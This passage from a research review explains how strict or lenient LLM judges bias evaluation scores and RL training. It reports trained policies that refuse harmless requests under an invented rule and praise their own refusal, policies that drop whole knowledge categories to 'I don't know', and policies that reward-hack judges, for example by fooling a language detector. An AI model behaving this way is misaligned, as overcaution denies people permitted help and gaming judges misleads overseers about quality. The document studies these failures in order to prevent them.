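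The same applies to a new prompt or reasoning setting, since either can change the error rates. In the study of 60 judge designs described earlier, raising the reasoning effort hardly changed average leniency, but the longest prompt tripled false rejections. LangChain and Microsoft, whose guidance Fiedler cites, recommend running a new judge on the same human-labelled answers as the old one. Evaluators could do the same after changing the reasoning setting.

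A report of judged scores should therefore give the exact judge model, the date, the full prompt, the reasoning setting, the number of runs and how unreadable replies were handled. It should also give the four outcome counts from the audit for each system, and the raw and corrected scores with their margins of error.

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) proposes a standard form for such details, called a Judge Card. It lists the model version, audit date, reruns and parsing rule, along with measures of how the judge responds to changes in its instructions. The card also combines these measures into one score, which is less useful. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.54 and GPT-5.4-mini 0.70, even though harmless rewording changed GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts no more often than rerunning the same prompt did. GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower because 31% of its changed verdicts were on clear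 cases with harmless rewording, but that percentage doesn't show how many verdicts changed.

### Moving the cut-off

If a judge separates right answers from wrong ones well but is too strict, an evaluator can ask it for a probability or a graded score instead of a yes or no, then use labelled answers to choose a lower cut-off for acceptance. Under the bell-curve assumption, Judge B could match Judge A's 5% false rejection rate while accepting 33% of wrong answers, compared with Judge A's 40%. If reasoning had turned Judge A into Judge B, lowering the cut-off would undo the added strictness and keep the improved ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

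A cut-off can also make the two kinds of error cancel, but only at one true pass rate. With a false rejection rate of 9.6% and a false acceptance rate of 22%, Judge B would report almost exactly 70% for a system that is right 70% of the time, but about 49% for one that is right 40% of the time. The evaluator therefore still has to apply the correction after choosing a better cut-off, using error rates measured again at that cut-off, preferably on answers not used to choose it.

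Correcting for strictness by moving the cut-off is harder with a reasoning judge. Reasoning concentrates the judge's probability on fewer scores, and when nearly all of it is on one score, moving the cut-off changes few verdicts. Averaging the scores from several runs may restore some of the gradation.

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests both the full score distribution and repeated runs. The judge analyses two attempts at a task and scores each on a 20-level scale. The method averages the levels, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, then averages the results over repeated runs and separate criteria. The test used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge attempts at Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the successful attempt got the higher score.

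| What changed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| One score token → 20 score tokens | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| One run → 16 runs | 74.7% | 77.4% |
| One criterion → three criteria | 75.2–76.4% | 78.3% |

Most of the gain from using more score tokens probably came from breaking ties. A standard judge gave both attempts the same score in 27% of pairs. The gap between successful and failed attempts, relative to its noise, grew only from 0.775 to 0.799, which would raise accuracy by less than one percentage point if the gaps followed a bell curve.

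Averaging over repeated runs seems to help, but 16 times as many runs added only 2.7 points. Using the distribution itself takes little extra work when the model exposes its probabilities. For models that don't, Kwok and colleagues describe a two-stage workaround.

These pairwise tests show better discrimination, but not the effect of moving an accept-or-reject cut-off. The mean score provides a finer scale on which to set that cut-off. Kwok and colleagues' experiments don't show whether a cut-off chosen on one set of tasks would give the same error rates on another.

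### Stating the bar in the rubric

Changing the instructions is easier and works without access to probabilities. Weng and colleagues had judges decide whether an agent's actions were safe under a written policy. They compared a strict policy with a lenient one that covered the same risks but used softer wording, such as "should avoid" instead of "must not", or "clear and significant violations" instead of "any violation". As a control, they also reworded the policy, and three people checked that each rewording kept the same meaning.

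The table shows the share of verdicts that changed between the strict and lenient policies. The last column shows the largest effect of any harmless rewording, minus the rate at which verdicts changed when the same prompt was run again.

| Judge | Strict to lenient policy | Harmless rewording |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5% | 9.1 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.5% | 2.7 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.0% | 0.0 points |
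| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% | 10.4 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0% | 6.4 points |

All but one of the 516 verdicts that changed between the strict and lenient policies went from "unsafe" to "safe", so wording reliably shifts verdicts in the intended direction. Even for Gemini 3 Flash, the real change had more than three times the effect of the largest cosmetic one, so Weng and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that judges react with comparable strength to both kinds of change.

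Cosmetic changes to a policy still matter when scores are close. Of these changes, moving an exception from the middle of the policy to a section at the front disrupted three of the five judges the most. Adding irrelevant details such as version numbers changed 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, mostly towards "unsafe". An evaluator who tidies up a rubric may therefore make the judge stricter by accident.

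The large effects also depend on the choice of cases. Strict and lenient human labels disagreed on half the cases in the main sample from this benchmark, but on only about 10% of the benchmark as a whole. A new policy would probably change fewer verdicts on an ordinary mix of cases. Weng and colleagues report how many verdicts changed but not how the false acceptance and false rejection rates changed, so an audit has to measure those rates again for each new rubric.

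### Making the judge substantiate its objections

A more targeted remedy is to limit what counts as a reason to reject. The two-phase prompt from the 2025 code study does this by having the judge list a program's obligations before checking them. Jin and Chen modelled the prompt on contract-based software review. Fixing the list first should make it harder for the judge to invent a requirement to justify an objection.

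The prompt requires only some extra text. It lowered false rejections in most of the comparisons described earlier, but it may have done so only by making the judges more lenient. Jin and Chen overstate GPT-4o's gain on HumanEval, describing the rise in the share of correct programs it accepted, from 52.4% to 72.0%, as 61 percentage points when it is 19.6.

In the 2026 study, Jin and Chen tested objections by running the judge's proposed repairs. Their filter applies only when the judge rejects a program and supplies a corrected version. It runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o, with four main outcomes:

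- If both versions pass and behave the same way, the repair was unnecessary and the filter accepts the original.
- If the original passes and the repair fails, the filter also accepts the original.
- If the original fails and the repair passes, the rejection stands.
- If both fail, the filter returns to the benchmark's own tests and lets the judge try again up to twice, with the failed tests in view. An unresolved rejection stands.

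The table shows false rejection and false acceptance rates in per cent, before and after filtering.

| Judge and benchmark | False rejections | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, HumanEval | 70.7 → 23.2 | 0.0 → 1.8 |
| GPT-4o, MBPP | 88.7 → 40.0 | 0.0 → 0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval | 46.0 → 8.7 | 1.9 → 3.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, MBPP | 61.2 → 27.2 | 5.3 → 5.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, HumanEval | 25.0 → 5.8 | 7.8 → 6.4 |
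| Gemini 2.0 Flash, MBPP | 30.1 → 10.2 | 11.1 → 10.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HumanEval | 82.3 → 27.4 | 4.9 → 6.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MBPP | 90.8 → 23.6 | 1.5 → 1.7 |

False rejections fell sharply for every judge. False acceptances rose by less than 2 points, except on QuixBugs, where the tests are less thorough and the rise was 2.5 points for four of the five judges. Gemini's false acceptances fell on the two larger benchmarks, but a filter that acts only on rejections can't remove a false acceptance, so the before and after figures may come from different runs.

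The filter has limited value because it needs good tests, and an evaluator with thorough tests can run the original program without needing a judge. The correct programs in this study should all pass the benchmark's tests, so the remaining false rejections presumably come from faulty extra tests or from replies without a usable repair. The filter is most useful where tests cover part of the requirement and the judge has to assess the rest. It also requires writing tests and running two programs safely, and it has no direct equivalent for essays or factual answers.

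### Combining several verdicts

An evaluator can also change strictness by collecting several verdicts on each answer. If n verdicts err independently, with false acceptance rate a and false rejection rate r, then:

- requiring all n to accept gives a false acceptance rate of aⁿ and a false rejection rate of 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ
- accepting if any one accepts gives a false acceptance rate of 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ and a false rejection rate of rⁿ

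The table shows what three independent verdicts would do for the two judges in the running example.

| Rule | Judge A: false rejections | Judge A: false acceptances | Judge B: false rejections | Judge B: false acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 5% | 40% | 15% | 15% |
| All three must accept | 14% | 6% | 39% | 0.3% |
| Majority | 0.7% | 35% | 6% | 6% |
| Any one may accept | 0.01% | 78% | 0.3% | 39% |

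Accepting an answer only when all verdicts agree that it is correct suits a lenient judge. Accepting it when any one verdict is favorable reduces false rejections by a strict judge. A majority vote reduces both false acceptances and false rejections for Judge B, but Judge A still accepts more than a third of wrong answers.

These figures are too optimistic if the verdicts share errors. Suppose Judge B always rejects 10% of correct answers because it misreads their notation, and its other false rejections are random. Accepting an answer if any one of three verdicts is favorable would then leave a false rejection rate of 10%, not 0.3%.

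*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) reports how often a judge repeats its errors. Qwen 2.5 72B graded students' short science answers as correct or incorrect, ten times each. All ten runs agreed on 85.6% of the answers, and 81.1% of those unanimous verdicts were right. About 16% of all answers therefore received the same wrong verdict ten times. If each run had independently erred 23% of the time, that would happen to fewer than one answer in a million. Some human labels may be wrong, but the gap is far too large for that to matter much.

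Different models may share fewer errors than repeated runs of one model. When Weng and colleagues reworded a policy, the verdicts that changed for both judges in any pair were less than 20% of those that changed for either. This suggests that mixed panels may help when the instructions cause the error, but the judges may still share errors caused by a bad reference answer or a question that none of them can solve.

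Even if a judge's repeated checks aren't independent, comparing several rules for combining them can show whether a conclusion depends on the judge's leniency. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, had an 8-billion-parameter model check mathematical solutions several times. They reported results when any check accepted the reasoning, when a majority did and when all did. On two sets of competition problems, a model trained by reinforcement learning scored higher than its base model under all three rules.

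Their measure counted a problem as solved if at least one of up to 1,024 attempts had both a right answer and sound reasoning, so false acceptances could accumulate. A judge with a false acceptance rate of 1% would accept at least one of 100 flawed attempts 63% of the time. Requiring every check to accept an attempt helps here, though it also rejects more good solutions. But all the checks came from the same model, so the range of results across the three rules does not reflect errors that the model makes every time.

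### Sending disagreements to a person

Disagreement between verdicts can also identify answers that need a human grader. Deng and colleagues accepted the judge's majority verdict only if enough of the ten runs agreed, and otherwise sent the answer to a person. The table compares their loosest requirement, agreement in at least six runs, with their strictest, agreement in all ten.

| Grading scheme | Answers graded by the judge | Accuracy on those answers |
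|---|---|---|
| Correct or incorrect | 98.2% → 85.6% | 77.4% → 81.1% |
| Five categories | 92.8% → 54% | 59.3% → 64.1% |

With two categories, the stricter requirement deferred another 12.6% of answers. The judge's majority verdict was right on only about 52% of these, so disagreement between runs did identify answers that the judge graded little better than chance. If people graded all the deferred answers correctly, overall accuracy would reach about 84%. This would require ten runs per answer and human grading for one answer in seven.

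The method worked less well with five categories. People would have to grade nearly half the answers, and even the judge's unanimous verdicts were right only 64% of the time, because deferral doesn't catch errors that the judge repeats.

An evaluator worried about a strict judge might instead have people recheck every rejection, but checking only one kind of verdict biases the grade. In the running example, Judge B rejects 360 of the 1,000 answers. Human graders would pass the 105 of these that are correct, but the 45 wrong answers Judge B accepted would still count as passes. The pass rate would rise from 64.0% to 74.5%, above the true 70%. Rechecking a random sample of acceptances as well would let the evaluator estimate the number of false acceptances and subtract it.

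## What strict and lenient judges do when used as rewards

When a judge supplies rewards, its verdict becomes a number, usually 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, the policy writes several answers to the same question and the judge assesses each one. The training program calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If the judge accepts or rejects every answer in a group, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that question.

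### The costly error changes as the policy improves

In the running example, Judge A accepts 95% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, and the stricter Judge B accepts 85% and 15%. The table shows which errors each judge makes as a policy improves.

| Policy's answers that are correct | Wrong answers among those A rewards | Wrong answers among those B rewards | Correct answers among those A rejects | Correct answers among those B rejects |
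|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89% | 77% | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 30% | 15% | 8% | 15% |
| 90% | 4% | 2% | 43% | 61% |

False acceptances matter most at the start of training, when a weak policy writes mostly wrong answers. When only 5% of answers are correct, 77% of the answers that even Judge B rewards are wrong. When 90% are correct, false acceptances are rare and most of the answers Judge B rejects are correct.

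A policy can improve even if most rewards go to wrong answers, as long as each correct answer is more likely to be rewarded than each wrong one. These shares therefore don't determine how well the policy learns.

### Random errors weaken the signal but keep its direction

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random from systematic errors. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the answer is correct, so every correct answer is equally likely to be rejected. The chance of a systematic error also depends on other features of the question or answer, such as its subject or notation.

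If a judge's errors are random, the average reward for a correct answer is the share of correct answers the judge accepts, and the average reward for a wrong answer is its false acceptance rate. The difference is Youden's J, which is 0.55 for Judge A, 0.70 for Judge B and 1 for a perfect judge. If a quarter of the answers to a question are correct, then after the group average is subtracted, a perfect judge's rewards are +0.75 for correct answers and −0.25 for wrong ones. The averages are +0.41 and −0.14 with Judge A, and +0.53 and −0.18 with Judge B. These rewards shrink in proportion to J, but they remain positive for correct answers and negative for wrong ones. The policy would learn nothing if J were zero and would learn to give wrong answers if J were negative.

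Dividing by the spread of rewards adds a second effect. For a large group of answers, the table shows the average gap between the advantages of correct and wrong answers, as a share of the gap under a perfect judge.

| Policy's answers that are correct | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24% | 39% |
| 50% | 59% | 70% |
| 90% | 54% | 51% |

Judge B gives the stronger signal until about 84% of the answers are correct. After that, Judge A's signal is slightly stronger, because Judge B's false rejections make its rewards vary more. The better judge for training can therefore change during training, even if both judges' error rates stay the same.

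In most experiments, policies tolerate random errors. *Checking the Checkers* reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions, which leaves a J of only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. With half the questions reversed, J was zero and the policy didn't learn. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed, although J was still 0.4.

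Results from Qwen models need some caution. In another experiment in the synthesis, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. One possible reason is that the Qwen model had seen the problems before, since it could complete 54.6% of them when given the first 60% of each problem. Of the 46 studies in the synthesis that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.

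A weaker signal can also lower the final result if training stops after a fixed number of steps or penalises the policy for moving far from the original model. In one study with both constraints, random errors lowered the final result by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending mostly on the model. That study left out a standard safeguard on the size of each update, and restoring it recovered about 6 points.

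At the same J, false acceptances seem to harm training slightly more than false rejections. *Checking the Checkers* cites *Rate or Fate?* (Rad and colleagues, 2026), which tested this on code generation. With J at 0.3, the policy scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances. With clean rewards it scored 20.8, so the kind of error mattered much less than the amount.

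### Repairing false rejections

*TinyV*, which found many correct answers among a rule-based checker's rejections, tested whether removing these false rejections improves training by sending only the rejected answers to a small language-model judge. According to *Checking the Checkers*, the policy reached 54.46% with the corrected rewards and 51.82% without them, and each training step took 6% longer with the judge. The false rejections slowed early learning and lowered the final score. The small judge's false acceptance rate is unknown, so the gain may also include the effect of rewarding some wrong answers.

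*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* corrects the rewards mathematically instead. One version treats each verdict in the same way as the correction for grades treats a pass rate:

corrected reward = (verdict − false acceptance rate) ÷ J

Under Judge B, an accepted answer would get 1.21 and a rejected one −0.21. Over many verdicts, correct answers then average 1 and wrong ones average 0, as they would with a perfect judge. The correction makes the rewards noisier, because the gap between the two rewards is 1/J. For a judge with a J of 0.1, the gap would be 10 instead of 1. The correction has to come after the step that subtracts the average and divides by the spread, since that step would otherwise cancel it.

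The other version of the correction needs only the false rejection rate. The training program estimates this rate by sending about a tenth of a rule-based checker's rejections to a small judge. In a test where the checker's false rejections depended on the answer's format, the policy scored 31.2 with this correction and 20.4 without it. With real checkers, the correction added only 1.2 to 2.8 points. Egashira and colleagues say such a correction effectively changes the learning rate, which fits the arithmetic for random errors.

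Neither version of the correction can fix errors that follow a pattern the error rates don't capture. In a separate study, some reference answers were wrong because they came from the policy's own mistakes, and the second version failed even when the researchers supplied the true error rates.

### When errors follow a pattern

To study systematic errors, Egashira and colleagues trained small models on sums of decimal numbers, where a program can always find the right answer, and deliberately added errors to the checker. Without the added errors, the models' accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

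Systematic false rejections mostly delayed learning. When the checker rejected correct answers that contained a common formatting mark, the policies stopped using the mark and then learned the arithmetic. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every answer in English. One policy, Qwen3-1.7B, switched to Chinese, and the other, OLMo3-7B, added repetitive text that fooled the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic. If false rejections depend on the subject of the question, a policy can't avoid them by changing how it writes, so a checker that rejects every answer in a subject area gives no useful signal there.

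A policy can learn to produce whatever triggers a systematic false acceptance, so these errors can stop or reverse learning even if they are rare at first. In one test, the checker accepted answers that were only close to the right one. By about step 50, it was accepting nearly all wrong answers, and progress stalled. When Egashira and colleagues halved the accepted range by keeping only one side of the right answer, the initial false acceptance rate fell but the final result was worse. In other tests, learning plateaued when the rewarded feature usually accompanied good working and collapsed when it was a common feature of bad working.

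Some false acceptances do less damage. *Checking the Checkers* describes a study in which incomplete tests accepted some faulty programs. These tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new tasks by only 0.20. Over 800 steps, the policy did not learn to produce more of the faulty programs that the tests accepted.

A real judge's error rates can also vary with the question and the policy. One judge without reference answers rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. A policy trained with such a judge would often get no credit for solving hard problems. The same judge caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one, so a judge that seems strict at the start of training could become lenient as the policy improves. Both measurements come from fixed sets of answers,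 and no study in the synthesis has tracked this judge through a training run.

### Strictness about one kind of question

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on using strict and lenient judges as rewards. In 814 runs, Yue and Vance trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected, and 0.5 for "I don't know". Each run used 750 questions for training and about 750 others for testing.

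The main judges were five open models with 8 to 13 billion parameters, used without reference answers. Each judge gave a probability that an answer was correct, and the training program accepted the answer if that probability was above a threshold. Raising the threshold made the judge stricter. The table shows the results for Llama with one judge, Qwen3.5-9B, on questions from the PopQA dataset. The judge's two error rates were measured on answers that Llama gave before training. The last column is the number of capitals that Llama could give correctly before training but declined to give afterwards.

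| Threshold for acceptance | False rejection rate | False acceptance rate | Wrong answers to new questions | "I don't know" to new questions | Former-state capitals refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (default) | 13% | 49% | 18% | 1% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 26% | 18% | 6% | 26% | 42% |
| 0.94 | 42% | 6% | 2% | 48% | 88% |
| 0.98 | 56% | 2% | 0.4% | 61% | 98% |
| Trained with the answer key | – | – | 11% | 10% | 2% |

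At the default threshold, the judge was so lenient that Llama learned to answer almost everything. Its true reward, which counts a correct answer as 100, "I don't know" as 50 and a wrong answer as 0, rose only from 80.7 to 81.7, compared with 83.7 for training with the answer key. At the strictest threshold, Llama almost never gave a wrong answer, but its true reward fell from 80.7 to 69.0.

Most of the strictest judge's false rejections result from its high threshold rather than poor judgment. At the 0.98 threshold, the judge accepted 37% of answers, although 83% were correct. Even if every accepted answer was correct, the judge must have rejected at least 1 − 0.37/0.83, or about 55%, of the correct ones. Its scores for individual answers determined which correct ones it rejected.

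These doubts were especially common for states that no longer exist. Of the 750 training questions, 17 asked for the capital of such a state. Llama answered 12 correctly, but the judge rejected 11 of those answers. It gave "Rome" a 0.96 probability of being right for the Roman Republic, which was too low to pass. After training, Llama refused to give 98% of the 187 former-state capitals it had been able to give before, none of which appeared in its training questions. It refused only 1% of the present-day capitals. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", Llama gave the right capital in 94% of the cases it had refused, so training had left most of this knowledge intact.

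General strictness accounts for part of this loss. As a control, Yue and Vance trained Llama with the answer key but rejected correct answers at random, often enough that Llama said "I don't know" about as often as it did under the judge. At the strictest setting, Llama refused 54% of the former-state capitals with random rejections, compared with 98% under the judge. At the 0.80 threshold, it refused 5% with random rejections and 42% under the judge, so the judge's pattern of rejections explains nearly all the loss there. The 42% is an average of five runs that ranged from 10% to 68%.

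### How twelve verdicts changed a whole category

To test the cause, Yue and Vance replaced the judge with a fixed list of rejections copied from its verdicts at the 0.80 threshold, then varied only the verdicts on the 12 correct answers about former states. Llama refused to answer 5% of the unseen questions about former states' capitals when all 12 answers were accepted and 90% when all 12 were rejected. Across the three runs in each condition, refusals ranged from 0% to 13% when the answers were accepted and from 79% to 100% when they were rejected.

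The change was barely visible in the overall results. Llama answered "I don't know" to 8% of ordinary test questions in the first condition and 6% in the second, with rewards of 74.1 and 71.4, respectively. A developer who monitored only these averages could miss the loss of a whole category.

At the strictest setting, a list copied from another judge, Mistral-Nemo-12B, gave a similar result from a higher starting point. Llama refused 31% of the capitals when none of the 12 answers were rejected, 85% when four were rejected and 97% when all 12 were rejected. Each figure is the average of two runs, which differed widely when no answers were rejected (9% and 54%).

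The reward for saying "I don't know" helps explain why a judge that rejects only some correct answers can lead a policy to refuse almost every question. If that reward is 0.5, answering is worthwhile only when the judge is more likely than not to accept. Under Judge A from the running example, even a guess with a 19% chance of being right is worth making, since the chance of acceptance is 0.95 × 0.19 + 0.40 × 0.81, or just over 0.5. Under Judge B, the break-even chance of being right is 50%, the same as under a perfect judge. But if a judge rejects 56% of correct answers at random, even an answer that is certain to be right earns only 0.44 on average, so the policy would do best to refuse every question.

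When a judge's rejections follow a pattern, the policy can keep answering the kinds of question whose answers the judge usually accepts. At its strictest threshold, the Qwen judge accepted 13% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 86% of those about present-day states. The first rate is below the break-even point and the second is above it, so the policy learns to refuse questions about former states and answer those about present-day states. The break-even point doesn't fully explain the refusals, because Llama stopped answering most questions in the category even when the copied list rejected only four of the 12 answers.

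The same arithmetic may explain why false rejections did more harm here than in the decimal sums, where only answering could earn a reward. On another dataset, NQ-open, grading against the answer key rejected 37% to 39% of correct answers because the key listed too few acceptable wordings. At that rate, an answer is worth giving only if it has at least about an 82% chance of being right. Four of the six Qwen policies trained with that key ended up saying "I don't know" to every question. They also lost knowledge. When forced to answer, they were right on only 4% of questions, compared with 26% before training.

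False acceptances of individual wrong answers spread much less. A policy often memorised a wrong answer that its judge had rewarded, but only for that question. A judge accepted its own policy's wrong answers more often than other judges did, by 34 percentage points on training questions and 3 points on new questions.

### Votes, references and the limits of the experiment

Combining the judges didn't protect the former-state answers. A majority vote of all five, with thresholds set so that the vote accepted 35% of answers, rejected 11 of the 12 for Qwen and 10 for Llama. The Qwen and Llama policies trained with this vote then refused 85% and 95% of the capitals they had known. The judges tend to reject the same answers, so a vote rejects them too. Yue and Vance measured a looser vote that rejected only two of the 12 for Qwen and four for Llama, but they did not train a policy with it. The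 result is therefore evidence against only the stricter vote.

A better-informed judge helped, but only when the threshold wasn't too high. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, or with the Qwen judge reading the reference answer, the policies kept answering the questions about former-state capitals. But when Yue and Vance raised the threshold until the judge with the reference accepted only 35% of answers, Llama again refused most of those questions.

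A different approach used no judge. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each question before training, then rewarded the policy for giving the majority answer if at least 20 samples agreed, and for saying "I don't know" otherwise. On average, policies trained this way earned almost the same true reward as those trained with the answer key, and they refused only 9% to 11% of the questions about former-state capitals. The method did less well when the untrained model was confidently wrong, as Qwen was on the TriviaQA questions.

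Strictness also had this effect on questions about which country a place is in. Before training, Llama had answered some of these questions correctly almost every time. It refused 83% of them after training with the strict judges, compared with 42% after training with equally strict random rejections. Both lost categories come from the same dataset of short questions. In a preliminary test with open-ended requests, the judges' rejections did not concentrate on particular categories, so Yue and Vance did not train policies on that task.

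These runs show what a judge's strictness does, whatever causes it, but none of them tests reasoning. The five judges had to reply "Yes" or "No", and their probabilities came from the first word of the reply. The appendices include no version in which those judges reason first, and Yue and Vance don't state whether Sonnet reasoned.

A reasoning judge would pose the same risk if its additional false rejections were mainly on one kind of question. That could happen if the judge solved each question first and rejected answers that differed from its own. But lack of knowledge explains only some of the Qwen judge's false rejections on TriviaQA. When it rejected Llama's correct answers at its strictest threshold, it could answer 67% of those questions correctly itself.

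Developers can look for such patterns before training. Yue and Vance recommend having the judge assess the answers that the untrained policy gives consistently, then counting the rejections for each kind of question. Running this check with the judge's thinking mode on and off would show whether reasoning moves rejections from one kind of question to another, even if the overall false rejection rate stays the same.

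### Reasoning and non-reasoning judges as rewards

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning and non-reasoning judges on open-ended instructions, such as writing an essay. These tasks have no single correct answer, so they used a larger reasoning model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and they used its scores to train smaller judges from Qwen3 models. The non-reasoning judges learned to predict the score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold standard's written reasoning and score, and were then trained with reinforcement learning to match the score.

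These judges then supplied the rewards for training three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. The policies showed reward hacking under every non-reasoning judge, as the judge's scores rose towards the maximum of 9 while the gold standard's scores rose at first and then fell. Larger non-reasoning judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it. Liu and colleagues also tested a penalty for moving away from the original model, using the largest of these judges, and it did not prevent the fall either.

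Under the reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters, both sets of scores kept rising. The gold standard's scores rose slowly for roughly 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Liu and colleagues found the reason when they read more than 100 outputs from a late stage of one Llama run. The policy refused harmless requests, claimed that an invented rule forbade them, and added text praising its own refusal. The gold standard gave these outputs high scores, even when its instructions warned specifically against this trick.

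The trick also worked on a different judge. On Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares two answers, this Llama policy scored 89.6% in creative writing, above much stronger models such as Gemini 2.5, but only 39.1% on the harder technical prompts. Training with the reasoning judge had therefore produced a policy that could score well with another judge, which doesn't necessarily mean that it wrote better answers. Liu and colleagues had no human ratings of the policies to check whether it did.

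Reasoning alone did not produce the high scores from the gold standard. The table shows how closely six trained judges agreed with the gold standard before policy training, and what happened to the policies afterwards. Agreement is measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect.

| Judge | Agreement with the gold standard | Policies' later scores from the gold standard |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | Fell after an early rise |
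| 14B, no reasoning, with written criteria for each task | 89.72 | Similar reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.10 | Similar reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.99 | Similar reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, imitation first | 85.94 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning, imitation first | 89.34 | Rose to a high level |

Judges that reasoned but had never imitated the gold standard's reasoning led to the same kind of reward hacking as non-reasoning judges. Policies trained with an untrained Qwen3-4B judge in thinking mode also improved little. Imitation may have made a judge share more of the gold standard's weaknesses as well as its strengths. If so, a policy that learned to fool the small judge would also fool the gold standard.

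A judge's agreement with the gold standard on a fixed test set poorly predicted the results of training with it. The 14B judge with written criteria agreed with the gold standard slightly more than any reasoning judge did, yet the policies trained with it still exploited it. *Checking the Checkers* reports a similar result in mathematics, where a checker that was far more accurate than a common rule-based one improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

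Among judges trained to imitate the gold standard, those that reasoned at greater length produced stronger policies on average. Liu and colleagues trained three 8B judges on the gold standard's reasoning at low, medium and high effort. The judges wrote an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens, and their agreement was 79.88, 85.99 and 89.34, respectively. Policies exploited the low-effort judge soonest and most severely. The medium-effort judge produced stronger policies, but on average they were weaker than those from the high-effort judge. Accuracy rose with reasoning length, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

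### Whether leniency explains the difference

Liu and colleagues did not measure leniency. Krippendorff's alpha, like other measures of agreement, doesn't show whether a judge scores too high or too low, and the paper doesn't report the average scores that the reasoning and non-reasoning judges gave the same answers.

A uniform difference in leniency couldn't explain the results. If one judge scored every answer a point lower than another, subtracting the group's average would remove the difference, and the policy would receive the same advantages. This doesn't hold for accept-or-reject rewards, where a stricter judge turns some rewards of 1 into 0 and changes how the answers compare.

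An experiment with pairwise judges strengthens this argument. Liu and colleagues also trained 8B judges to choose the better of two answers, and rewarded each answer by the share of comparisons it won within its group. A judge that only compares answers can't be lenient overall, yet training with the non-reasoning judge still led to reward hacking, while training with the reasoning judge still produced answers that scored highly under the gold standard. The reasoning judge was also more accurate, agreeing with the gold standard's choice in 94.8% of cases, compared with 90.0% for the non-reasoning judge.

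Leniency towards particular outputs could still matter. By the end of training, the non-reasoning judges gave nearly full marks to answers that the gold standard scored poorly. The reasoning judges also gave nearly full marks, including to needless refusals, but so did the gold standard. The experiment shows which judge's errors the gold standard shared, but showing which judge was too lenient would require human ratings.

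An experiment on tasks with known answers could separate reasoning's effect on a judge's leniency from its effect on accuracy. It would train the same policy with one judge, once with thinking on and once with it off. A third run would keep thinking off but adjust the judge's threshold so that it initially accepted as many answers as the reasoning judge. If the third policy matched the one trained with the reasoning judge, the change in leniency could explain the effect. If the reasoning judge still produced a better policy, its advantage would have to come from which answers it accepted. The experimenters would also need to measure both error rates on the policy's own answers throughout training, for each kind of question, because the judge's errors at the start may not be the ones the policy learns from later.
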